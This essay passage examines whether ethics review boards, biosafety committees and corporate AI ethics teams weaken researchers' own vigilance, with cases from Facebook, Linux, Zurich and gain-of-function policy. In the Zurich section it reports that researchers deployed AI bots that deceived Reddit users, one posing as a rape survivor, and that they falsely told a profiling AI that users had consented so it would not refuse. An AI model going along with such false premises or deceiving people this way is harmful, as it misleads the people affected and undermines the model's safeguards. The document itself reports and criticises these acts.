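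Wynn found that most of those who wrote at length regarded careful thought about ethics as a moral imperative, whatever they felt about committees. Several found discussions with colleagues in their departments more useful than the form, which one called "the least helpful thing I did concerning issues of ethics". These people evidently still felt responsible for ethics themselves. Their low opinion of the committee may have protected them, since a researcher who thinks a committee understands nothing about fieldwork is unlikely to rely on it to notice harm. Misplaced trust would be more likely to crowd out a sense of responsibility among researchers who respect their committees, and few of those researchers write articles attacking them.

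One respondent did describe shifting blame. Anthropologists were arguing fiercely about colleagues who worked for the US military, and this person thought it wise to get approval and so "shift some of the responsibility and attention elsewhere". The motive here is to deflect criticism, which does not show that the person took less care in the field.

Wynn found that researchers who received their degrees in the 1970s and 1980s were as likely to seek approval as those who finished after 2005. One might expect the youngest to care least if years under review had eroded people's sense of responsibility, but Wynn asked for opinions about committees and did not measure how careful anyone was. She also recruited partly through her own contacts, could not calculate a response rate, and suspected that people with memorable experiences of review were more likely to reply.

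### Unfair treatment and concealment

Researchers who don't respect a review board may mislead it. In *The IRB Paradox* (2005), Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher suggested that overzealous boards can make investigators feel wronged, and that some of these investigators then deceive the board. A board can rarely detect this. They drew on research into organisational justice, which studies how fairly people think their institutions treat them. In a later survey with Barbara Tabachnick, they asked 886 experienced scientists to rate 45 characteristics of a review board, and the scientists placed a high value on fairness and respect.

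Schrag gives an example of such deception. The anthropologist Mary Gray was studying the sexual identities of teenagers and did not want to ask their parents for permission. She exaggerated the danger of asking, and the board approved her plan. She may well have been right that telling parents could harm some of the teenagers. If so, she misled the board because she felt responsible for them. But a less scrupulous researcher could use the same tactic to hide a real risk.

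Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed several thousand scientists with NIH funding and found that those who felt unfairly treated were more likely to admit to misbehaviour (*Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors*, 2006). In an earlier report on the same survey, 7.6% of respondents said that within the past three years they had got around minor requirements for research on people, such as those on consent or confidentiality, while 0.3% admitted to ignoring major ones.

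The study offers only indirect support for the paradox. Its questions were about fairness in scientific careers, such as whether rewards matched effort, and not specifically about ethics boards. A scientist who misbehaves may also decide afterwards that the system is unfair, because that makes the behaviour easier to excuse. Most of the misbehaviour was unrelated to harming research subjects.

If Keith-Spiegel and Koocher are right, though, boards face a trade-off. Researchers who trust a board completely may check less themselves, while those who despise it will tell it less about what they are doing, so it will catch fewer dangers. Treating researchers with respect should reduce concealment, but it probably won't keep them from trusting the board too much.

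### Evidence that boards make researchers more careful

Defenders of review boards can point to cases where a board changed how people worked. In *Research Ethics From the Inside*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former IRB chair at a consulting firm recalls setting up the board in 1994 only because a funder demanded it for one small project. Managers came to treat the board as important, departments without a member asked for seats, and the firm eventually agreed to submit all its research on people, including work the rules did not require the board to review.

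When the firm planned telephone surveys about violence between partners, the board worried that a violent partner might overhear. The researchers added a question about whether it was safe to talk and reminded people that they could hang up at any time. This is a direct example of crowding in, because the board raised a danger and the researchers found a way to reduce it. In a later project in Africa, health ministries wanted the survey teams to treat people who tested positive for syphilis, since one pill could cure them. The firm's researchers and its board both struggled with the idea at first because they saw their job as collecting data, but the ministries insisted and the board came to see the change as an improvement. The board had shared the researchers' narrow view of their job until outsiders with different duties corrected it.

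The chair is defending the institution and chose the examples. The examples show that reviewers can improve a study, but not that the researchers were more alert during their next study.

Some of Wynn's respondents, however, described a lasting change. People who had served on a committee often came to value review and passed this view on to their colleagues. Another respondent welcomed compulsory review because the department had discussed ethics too little and some colleagues had advised doctoral students to do covert research. Researchers there evidently had a weak sense of responsibility before any committee reviewed their work.

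A protocol can also make it harder for an investigator to avoid blame. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University told his board that his team would not record the names of people it surveyed about deaths in Iraq, but the team's forms had a space for names. Because the promise was in writing, the university could hold him to it, and it suspended his right to lead research on people. Schrag, a critic of the boards, counts this as a success.

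Broader claims of success are hard to assess. Babb infers from an apparent lack of biomedical scandals in recent decades that the system protects people, but Schrag replies that scandal is a matter of opinion and that some trial participants have died. Serious abuses in social science were rare to begin with, so he sees no reason to credit the committees for their absence.

### Facebook and the Linux patches

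Public scandals show more about how researchers use approval after something goes wrong. In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, hiding some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of the negative posts from another. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones. The largest effect was tiny (d = 0.02), but many people were angry that a company had tried to change users' moods without asking them.

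No university board had approved the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the co-authors worked, said its board had decided no review was necessary because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. Board approval therefore cannot have made the experimenters less careful, although Cornell's decision may have reassured its own researchers.

Susan Fiske, the journal's editor, told The Atlantic that the study had concerned her until the authors said their local board had approved it. If she remembered this correctly, she stopped worrying because of an approval the board had never given. This is one of the few cases in which someone describes relaxing because of a review. However, Fiske was an outsider checking a finished study, so her relief could affect what the journal published but not what happened to Facebook's users. Swissinfo's *How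 a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* notes that Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used false names to send deliberately flawed patches to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They wanted to see whether the maintainers would spot the flaws, and said they had stepped in before any of the flawed code could be merged. Critics objected that the maintainers were unwitting research subjects. Wu and Lu explained that they had not applied to the institutional review board (IRB) at first because they had not considered the study research on people. They consulted the board after the experiment, once the criticism had begun, and it determined that the study was not human research.

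Wu and Lu then cited the board's decision in defence of their work. The maintainers were not satisfied, and they banned contributions from the university in April 2021 after receiving more suspicious patches from the same research group. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. Nobody had reviewed the experiment in advance, so a board's approval cannot have weakened the researchers' sense of responsibility when they ran it. The board also decided only the narrow legal question of whether the study counted as research on human subjects, not whether it was right to waste volunteers' time or put a widely used program at risk.

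### The Zurich experiment

The covert study on r/changemyview is a better test, because a committee did examine it beforehand. According to Swissinfo, a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted it in April 2024 with three other studies, none of which used AI bots. The researchers later told the forum's moderators that a provision let them apply for a group of studies before settling the details of each. The committee responded to the submission with the non-binding advice described earlier.

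The university says the lead researcher left in September, before beginning the study. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) dates the experiment to between November 2024 and March 2025. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, the moderators' public account, says the committee had authorised arguments based on values. During the experiment, the team switched to arguments tailored to each person without first consulting the committee, using another AI to guess the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. Under the letter that Malone-Gawu reprints, a change in how researchers collect data would have required a new form.

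The moderators learned of this from a message the team sent after the experiment. The team described the message as a disclosure step in a study approved by the university's IRB, and gave the approval number. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the team also cited the approval in a draft of its paper. The team thus presented its work as approved from the start, before the moderators had complained to the university.

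The university's response left responsibility even less clear. Its ethics commission told the moderators that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator, but had no power to prevent publication. The university argued that the risks were minimal and the insights important. After the story spread, the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also told Swissinfo that responsibility lay with the researchers, because nobody from the university had been working on the project during the experiment. The researchers remained anonymous for fear of reprisals. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

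The evidence points more towards a deliberate choice by the team than towards carelessness caused by approval. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the committee's recommendations. They admitted breaking the forum's rules but said the question was so important that the study was worth doing anyway, which implies that they had weighed the harm, rightly or wrongly.

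The team's unreviewed change of design is the strongest sign of crowding out. The team may have felt that its approval covered whatever came next, which would be a clear case of a compliance mindset or perhaps of moral licensing. It may equally have avoided asking the committee because it expected an objection. Or it may have thought that the committee no longer had any say because the lead researcher had left Zurich. Nothing the researchers have said in public shows which explanation is right.

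The team did look for harm, since it says it read every comment before posting. But Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, wonders in *do not worry about ethical implications* what the team could have rejected if it approved a comment in which a bot claimed to be a male survivor of rape. His title comes from the team's instructions to its profiling AI, which falsely said that users had consented, presumably to stop the AI from refusing. The researchers were looking for harmful sentences and seem to have given little weight to the deception itself or its effect on the forum.

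Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asking whether people will still trust that they aren't debating with bots. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI's comments, argues that the usual rules for research on people focus on individual consent and can miss harm to a community. Under American rules, IRBs are also not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review was designed to fill this gap. An investigator who relies on the review form to define harm will be least prepared for harm to communities and for the long-range effects of her findings.

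The Zurich committee says it will now coordinate with online communities before such experiments. The moderators say they would have refused this one but are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

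## Biosafety committees and dual-use research

Biologists who work with dangerous organisms also need a committee's approval, but most of the people they could harm are not taking part in the study. An escaped virus can infect laboratory staff, their families and strangers. Even after the experiment ends, somebody may use the published results to make a weapon. Dual-use research is work that is meant to help people but could also be used to harm them. Institutions set up biosafety committees (IBCs) to prevent accidents, but for decades no US rule made anyone at a university responsible for preventing misuse.

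### What the committee looks at

The NIH Guidelines have governed research on genetically modified viruses in the United States for nearly 50 years. Under them, a microbiologist who wants to study such a virus first assesses the risk herself. She then proposes a containment level, chooses equipment and procedures to match, and sends her protocol to the institutional biosafety committee (IBC).

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy to replace the Guidelines and describes the committee's job in much the same way. The committee would assess for itself what containment the work needs, and check the facilities, the procedures, and the staff's training and expertise. It would have at least five members, two of whom represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Approval would last up to three years, and the microbiologist would need the committee's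 agreement before making any change that could affect the safety assessment.

Most daily safety work stays with the principal investigator, who has to train and supervise her staff, correct their mistakes, keep the equipment working and report incidents.

A biosafety committee asks about exposure and escape. It does not normally ask whether a study is worth doing or how someone else could misuse the results. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends giving biosafety and ethics committees a formal duty to consider misuse, with screening questions on their forms and training for members. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, discusses a similar proposal from two German scientific bodies and argues that professional self-governance is not enough to protect biosecurity. Committee members who know how to protect patients or contain a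 virus may know little about terrorism.

Some committees also define their task as compliance. The charter of the institutional biosafety committee at UNT Health, a university in Texas, makes it responsible for ensuring that biosafety activity meets federal mandates. This is only one charter, and the committee's members may well think hard about harm, but a researcher who reads it could conclude that meeting the mandates is enough.

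### Scientists who held back unasked

A 2007 survey gives some idea of what researchers did about misuse when no rule required them to act. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, ran it with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (National Research Council, 2009) reports that they e-mailed a random sample of 10,000 of the 24,194 AAAS life scientists with working e-mail addresses. About 16% completed the questionnaire, or 20% counting partial replies.

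One question asked whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260 (15%) said they had. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* breaks down the changes, and respondents could name more than one:

| Change made because of concern about misuse | Scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
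| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting research | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

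The answers about projects, funding and research areas overlap, so between 4% and 10% of respondents had given up or avoided some work. They apparently saw preventing misuse as their own job and made some sacrifice to do it.

The survey's result surprised most of the committee that ran it. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of 59 attendees guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had changed what they did because of dual-use concerns. Journals showed few such changes. The American Society for Microbiology had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems, and authors had modified only four as a result. Most of the changes in the survey happened before scientists submitted manuscripts, while they were choosing projects and talking to colleagues.

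If a scientist decides not to propose a dangerous project, no committee has to catch its dangers. But Sagan's argument about extra safeguards implies that scientists who trusted a committee might start submitting ideas they would once have dropped.

The low response rate makes the 15% unreliable. People who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to reply, and the National Research Council warns against applying the results to American life scientists in general. If nobody who ignored the question had changed anything, the 260 would be only 2.6% of the sample. The survey came six years after the anthrax letters of 2001, which the US government traced to an army microbiologist, so concern may have been unusually high. Respondents were also describing their own conduct and had reason to present it well.

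Some regulation also existed already. Since 2002, scientists holding certain listed pathogens and toxins, called select agents, had been required to register. In a separate survey that the National Academies cite, all 28 scientists who replied had dropped at least one project because of those rules. A rule can evidently reduce dangerous work by making it more trouble, without making anyone feel more responsible. But 11% of the respondents who had never worked with select agents had also changed their research, and avoiding paperwork is unlikely to explain all of those changes.

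Scientists who considered their current work open to misuse were much more likely to have made a change (38%, compared with 11% of the rest). Some of the 11% may have already abandoned the work that worried them. Recognising the danger seems to matter a great deal, but scientists did not always recognise it. The survey listed seven kinds of experiment that a national advisory board had singled out for possible special review. Of the 82 scientists doing such experiments, 30% (about 25 people) did not consider their research dual-use. The board might have disagreed with them, but these scientists were not necessarily wrong, since the board never assumed that every experiment of these kinds would be dangerous.

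Some 87% of respondents thought the lead scientist, or principal investigator, should make the initial evaluation of a project's potential for misuse, while only 26% wanted more federal oversight. Scientists have an interest in avoiding oversight, so this is poor evidence that self-assessment works. But 60% also thought funders should require applicants to attest that they had considered misuse, which means many were willing to sign their names to the decision.

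One survey cannot show whether later rules weakened this sense of responsibility. Repeating it with scientists today would help, but any change could reflect fading memories of 2001 as easily as the effects of review.

### The bird flu papers

The gap between preventing accidents and preventing misuse became public in 2011. To find out whether H5N1 bird flu could start a human pandemic, two research teams, in Rotterdam and Wisconsin, had produced forms of the virus that could spread between mammals. Local reviewers had approved the work, and the teams had written it up for *Science* and *Nature*.

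In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it supported publishing both papers, though six of its eighteen voting members opposed publishing the Rotterdam paper. Both appeared in full that year.

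The local reviewers had considered whether the laboratories could contain the virus. They had not been asked to judge what readers might do with the papers, which was what worried the board. By the time the board objected, the experiments were over, and the only remaining decision was how much to publish.

According to *H5N1*, a 2014 account of the episode, the board handled that decision badly. The board had to keep the manuscripts confidential, which led to leaks, misunderstandings and false reports that members could not correct. The Dutch government meanwhile invoked European export-control law. *H5N1* proposes replacing the board with a presidential commission and placing requirements on funders, institutions and researchers, who can act much earlier.

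Local approval probably did not make the two teams careless about misuse. They openly defended the research as preparation for a pandemic, and would probably have defended it just as firmly without committee review. In January 2012 their leaders and other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such work, which lasted about a year. The pause may have reflected a sense of responsibility, a wish to avoid regulation, or both.

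In 2005 the InterAcademy Panel, a network of science academies, warned that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of research. Academies in more than 60 countries supported the statement, which is reprinted in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. It described a duty that local reviewers' approval did not cover.

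### Boston University's coronavirus

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a coronavirus they had made by combining parts of two strains. News reports caused an outcry. The university replied that its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, and that the new virus was less dangerous than the original strain.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of the NIH, had funded some of the group's research. An official there said that the grant applications had not described this experiment and that the institute had learned of it from the news. She indicated that the researchers should have discussed it with the institute first. The university answered that it had no duty to tell the institute because it had paid for the experiment with its own money, and that the federal money had supported tools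 the team used.

In this case the local committee had answered a real safety question, and the dispute was over who else should have known about the experiment. The researchers could cite the committee's review, the committee had no obvious duty to consult the funder, and the funder could review only what somebody sent it. An experiment can therefore miss the funder's review even when none of the three has become less careful.

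The university's reply is a poor guide to what researchers were thinking in the laboratory, because universities write such statements for critics and lawyers after a scandal has begun. The reply does sound compliance-minded, since it addressed what the rules required rather than whether the institute might have raised a useful objection.

In both cases, the known facts are better explained by gaps in the review system than by researchers becoming less vigilant. The H5N1 reviewers had no authority over misuse, and it was unclear whose approval the Boston team needed for work it did not charge to a federal grant. Urging scientists to feel more responsible would not have solved either problem. Approval may also have made some of the researchers less watchful, but neither case shows whether it did.

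American law also left it unclear who was responsible for safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes oversight as a mix of law, guidance and self-governance that depends on the organism and the experiment. No overarching federal law covered laboratory biosafety, and most federal policy did not apply to privately funded work.

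### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the US government published a policy that combined its rules on dual-use research with those on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Investigators first had to decide whether their work fell into a category that needed extra review. Their institution then checked their answer, and the funder decided what should happen next. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the policy was due to take effect in May 2025.

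The 2024 policy had hardly any time to work. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a pathogen or toxin more dangerous in certain ways. NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that the order superseded its arrangements for the policy. It stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to search their own projects for it. Investigators therefore still had to identify dangerous work, but the process for dealing with it was gone.

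The order called for a replacement within 120 days. In spring 2026, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, complained that the deadline had passed. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. "Potential" cases, which might turn out to be dangerous, can receive money only after a single federal body has reviewed them.

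The investigator still decides first whether the work might qualify, but now has to attest to that decision in writing before applying for funding. If she decides it might, she and a review committee at her institution, separate from the IBC, analyse its risks and benefits. If a funder is interested, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The federal body should then make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

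The researcher's duty continues after the decision. She must keep evaluating her research, and if it may meet the definition of dangerous research, she must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. This duty covers unexpected results that appear when no reviewer is present, which the sociologist's approval letter did not cover.

The policy requires everyone involved to "maintain robust vigilance". An investigator who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose her federal funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Because she can be penalised for failing to recognise the danger, she has a reason to look for it.

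But a researcher also has reasons not to look for danger. If she attests that her project is harmless, the application can proceed, while admitting doubt brings extra work and perhaps a refusal. The federal body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations a year, but it does not have to audit any. Later, an extra test that reveals a danger could shut down her laboratory's main project, which might otherwise continue for years. The penalty gives her a reason to look only if she thinks someone else could discover what she missed.

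The survey suggests that much may depend on that first answer. The seven outcomes in the new definition closely match the seven kinds of experiment on the 2007 questionnaire, where three in ten scientists doing such work did not see it as dual-use. The new policy also requires a judgment about whether the consequences for society could be serious, which leaves even more room for disagreement. *Dual-Use Quickscan* describes an online tool that helps researchers assess their own work, and training could help too. Researchers may wrongly answer "no" because they misunderstand the question or because they have stopped caring, and these two problems need different remedies.

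SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the definition's vague wording will confuse scientists about what the government will fund. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Vague rules with heavy penalties could also encourage scientists to protect themselves by referring almost everything to the committee, and reviewing many harmless cases would leave its members less time for dangerous ones.

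The policy addresses both earlier gaps. Work like the H5N1 studies would face a federal decision before funding, rather than an argument over publication afterwards. Universities that receive federal life sciences funds must also evaluate research they pay for themselves, like the Boston University work. However, they only have to report once a year on potentially dangerous research that is not federally funded, so a funder could still learn about an experiment from the news.

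Much of this system was not yet operating in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance within 120 days, or by mid-November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still told institutions in late November to watch for that guidance. Projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous remained paused. Institutions have until January 2027 to set up their new review committees.

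### Incident reports and behaviour at the bench

NIH's separate reform of everyday biosafety is also unfinished. NIH published a draft policy on 19 August 2026 and closed the public consultation two months later. It had scheduled the final version for the autumn (*Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, 2026), but the draft was still under consideration in late November.

The present Guidelines cover genetic material that scientists have made or recombined. The draft policy would also have the committees oversee work with natural pathogens, toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. It would let one member or a small group approve many low-risk projects, leaving the full committee more time for the rest. The required risk assessment would still concern accidental exposure and release, so the other committee would still handle most questions of misuse. A researcher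 with a troubling result would have two local committees to consider, and each committee could assume that the other was dealing with it.

Institutions would have to publish their incident reports online. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, they already have to publish the minutes of IBC meetings held since June 2025. Publicity might make laboratories more careful, but it might also make people reluctant to report embarrassing mistakes. The draft partly addresses this risk by letting institutions report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

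Even good incident data would be a poor measure of vigilance. A laboratory that reports ten spills may be careless, or it may be reporting spills that other laboratories hide. A researcher would have to watch people at the bench to learn about their safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that govern how they treat danger at work. She could record whether they wear the right protection when no inspection is due, whether they correct one another, and whether they stop when equipment behaves oddly.

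The reform offers an unusual chance to do this. Six months after NIH publishes the final policy, some laboratories that work only with natural pathogens would come under compulsory IBC review for the first time. Other laboratories, which work with modified organisms, have been under it for years. Observers would need to visit both groups before and after the change. If staff in the newly reviewed laboratories became more or less careful while staff in the others did not change, that would be evidence of review's effect. The comparison would work only at institutions whose committees do not already review natural pathogens voluntarily.

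## Corporate ethics and responsible AI teams

A biosafety committee can stop an experiment from starting, but the specialists who look for harm in a technology company's products can often only advise whoever decides whether to launch them.

Suppose a company is building a tool that ranks job applicants. It has published AI principles that include fairness and has hired a responsible AI team. Shortly before launch, the product has to pass a review gate. The engineers describe their data and intended users on a form, and a specialist tests whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. She finds that it does, slightly, and recommends another month of work. The decision belongs to a product manager, who coordinates the project and has promised senior managers a launch date.

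The engineers may have assumed that the specialist would catch any unfairness. She did, but she cannot stop the launch, and the manager can go ahead knowing that the product went through review. Without the review, though, perhaps nobody would have tested the rankings.

### Codes and ethics programmes

Companies had codes of conduct, ethics training and hotlines long before they had AI teams. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. It found that having a written code made no detectable difference to how people behaved, once other features of the workplace were taken into account. Enforcement did seem to matter, as employees made fewer unethical choices at companies that enforced their codes. Much of this research is correlational, and companies that enforce their codes probably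 have more conscientious managers too. Still, if written rules commonly weakened people's own morals, one might expect codes to make conduct worse, and on average they apparently do not.

What employees think an ethics programme is for may also matter. Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance*, surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. Compliance-based programmes aim to prevent, detect and punish violations, while values-based programmes appeal to ideals that employees are supposed to share. Employees who saw their programme as values-based reported less misconduct around them and more willingness to raise problems. Seeing a programme as compliance-based was also associated with better results, but less strongly. The harmful programmes were those that employees thought existed to protect top managers from blame.

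This suggests that rules and penalties don't necessarily produce a compliance mindset, and that cynicism about a programme's purpose may do more damage. But the same employees described both the programme and the conduct around them, so those who liked their employer may have described both too favourably.

A study of banks by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) comes closer to testing crowding out. They examined large banks that appointed chief risk officers, partly in response to pressure from regulators, and found that the appointments were associated with larger holdings of new and risky derivatives. They offer two explanations. Risk officers may have favoured derivatives as a way to increase returns, and trading managers may have policed themselves less once somebody else had the job, an effect they call "organizational licensing". In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) cite the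 study when they warn that ethical procedures can backfire.

The study has an advantage over most evidence on this question because it records what professionals did rather than what they said. However, it measured the banks' holdings and not the managers' vigilance, so licensing is an inferred explanation. Banks that planned to take more risk may have been more inclined to appoint a risk officer.

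### Ethics owners

Technology companies began hiring more ethics staff in the late 2010s, after a series of scandals over personal data and biased algorithms. Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people, most of whom they call "ethics owners", at companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. In corporate language, the owner of a project oversees it across the company but is not solely responsible for it. The title therefore doesn't relieve anyone else of responsibility, although a busy engineer might well think it does.

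One interviewee described responsibility moving upwards as companies matured, from managers in data science and engineering who were "doing it for the right reasons" to boards, senior executives and chief lawyers concerned with the company's exposure to risk. This is one person's impression, though the shift it describes resembles crowding out. The change could still make products safer, because executives, unlike most engineers, can stop a launch.

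Metcalf and colleagues also worry that ethics checklists and software packages may offer only "the illusion of completion". If the hiring tool passes its test for bias against women, the engineers may consider fairness dealt with and never ask how it treats disabled applicants. This warning about the compliance mindset is plausible, but Metcalf and colleagues did not compare teams with and without checklists, so they cannot say how often checklists have this effect.

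They also noticed an opposite danger. Codes, training and checklists often leave it to the individual engineer to make the right choice. When something goes wrong, the company can then blame her rather than its own deadlines and incentives. In that case, corporate ethics has made her officially accountable for harm she had little power to prevent.

### Specialists without authority

Four years later, the interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* showed how weak the specialists' position could be. Colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help. But product managers controlled the time and money, and the company judged everyone by measures such as revenue and user numbers. Teams often consulted the specialists only after training a model, when major changes would delay the launch. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, and one intern had three bosses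 in three months.

Some product teams saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand all of it to the specialists. This was particularly unhelpful because the product teams were the ones who understood the models. When a specialist recommended software for measuring fairness, other engineers asked what score they had to reach: "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" That is close to asking "is this allowed?", but it is also a reasonable question from someone who has to measure unfairness and doesn't know how much is too much.

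The most telling interview was with Siva (a pseudonym), a director at a large technology company who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and saw no need to, because "launches are reviewed". He said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

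Siva seems to have trusted the review process to find harm instead of looking for it himself. But he may only have been defending his employer to a stranger. He also made the fair point that small teams could not audit every product. And there is no evidence that he would have looked for racial bias if the company had not reviewed its launches.

The specialists, by contrast, felt the responsibility acutely. One of them, Dave, left his company because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he would have had no protection if he blew the whistle. A review team may therefore concentrate felt responsibility in a few people rather than reduce the total. That would do harm mainly if those people could not act on what they found. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody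 carried out.

In the earlier calculation of when review does net harm, *r* is the share of harms that reviewers catch. When managers ignore reviewers' recommendations, the effective *r* is lower. If a team detects 60% of harms but persuades managers to fix only a third of those, its effective *r* is 20%.

Twenty-one of the 25 interviewees worked on or studied ethics, so most of this evidence comes from specialists describing their colleagues. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements.

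### Engineers and the supply chain

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers who worked in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that an engineer can use a part without knowing how it works. One interviewee had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because others had built it, and he thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. An engineer working further from the final product compared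 himself to someone who makes equipment for producing pipe that a customer then turns into gun barrels.

Review plays only a small part in these accounts. The translation engineer relied on a division of labour that would exist without any ethics team. Another interviewee said he did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it. A technical lead whose company built virtual reality software for defence clients was glad to have programme managers as a "buffer" between him and the customers.

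In a few cases, though, a formal process kept engineers away from ethical questions. Some teams had contractors write model cards, documents that describe a model's limits and intended uses. At one company, executives cancelled two large contracts on ethical grounds, and an engineer on the project learned of it from an announcement. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part. The executives may have prevented harm, but the engineer got no practice in making such a judgment himself.

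Other engineers acted without any formal process. One woman's team was assigned to track garment workers on video. In the footage she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and she realised that the system would record their breaks as idle time. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to adapt its face detection software to identify people. The garment case suggests that engineers feel more responsible when they can see who might be hurt. When a contractor fills in the review form, engineers lose one occasion to consider who that might be.

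Later work describes the same problem on a larger scale. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) finds that AI supply chains create a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) makes a similar argument about organisations, where several teams and levels of management can share responsibility until nobody is answerable for a harmful outcome. A company's review team can help with the internal problem by naming someone to decide, but it may have no access to suppliers' data and design choices.

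### What had changed by 2026

Many companies have since made their ethics work more formal. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft Research, which is part of the industry they assess. The early studies describe a few motivated individuals testing for fairness when they found time, or teams reacting after outsiders discovered a bias. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs, regular testing, oversight boards and compulsory checklists. Some companies count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

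Practitioners also became more aware of possible harms as these arrangements spread. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. In several other studies, practitioners said they first realised the subject mattered when their company introduced a policy on it. That would be crowding in, because the policy gave them a new concern.

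Developers may have felt little responsibility for harm even before formal review. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a 2019 study of developers, most respondents treated responsibility as satisfying customers, contracts and the law. The exception was a developer of healthcare AI, who felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users.

However, the formal arrangements often lack support. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work too little priority compared with building and launching products. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises, and they blamed a shortage of time and staff. If they are right, the remedy is to fund review properly rather than reduce it. Algorithm review boards, which resemble IRBs, remain rare and often have no clear authority.

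Tools meant to help people find problems can also make them less alert. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study of data scientists using interpretability tools, which are supposed to show why a model produces a given output. The data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in the model. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Reviewers who checked only whether such a tool had been used would approve the work of both groups.

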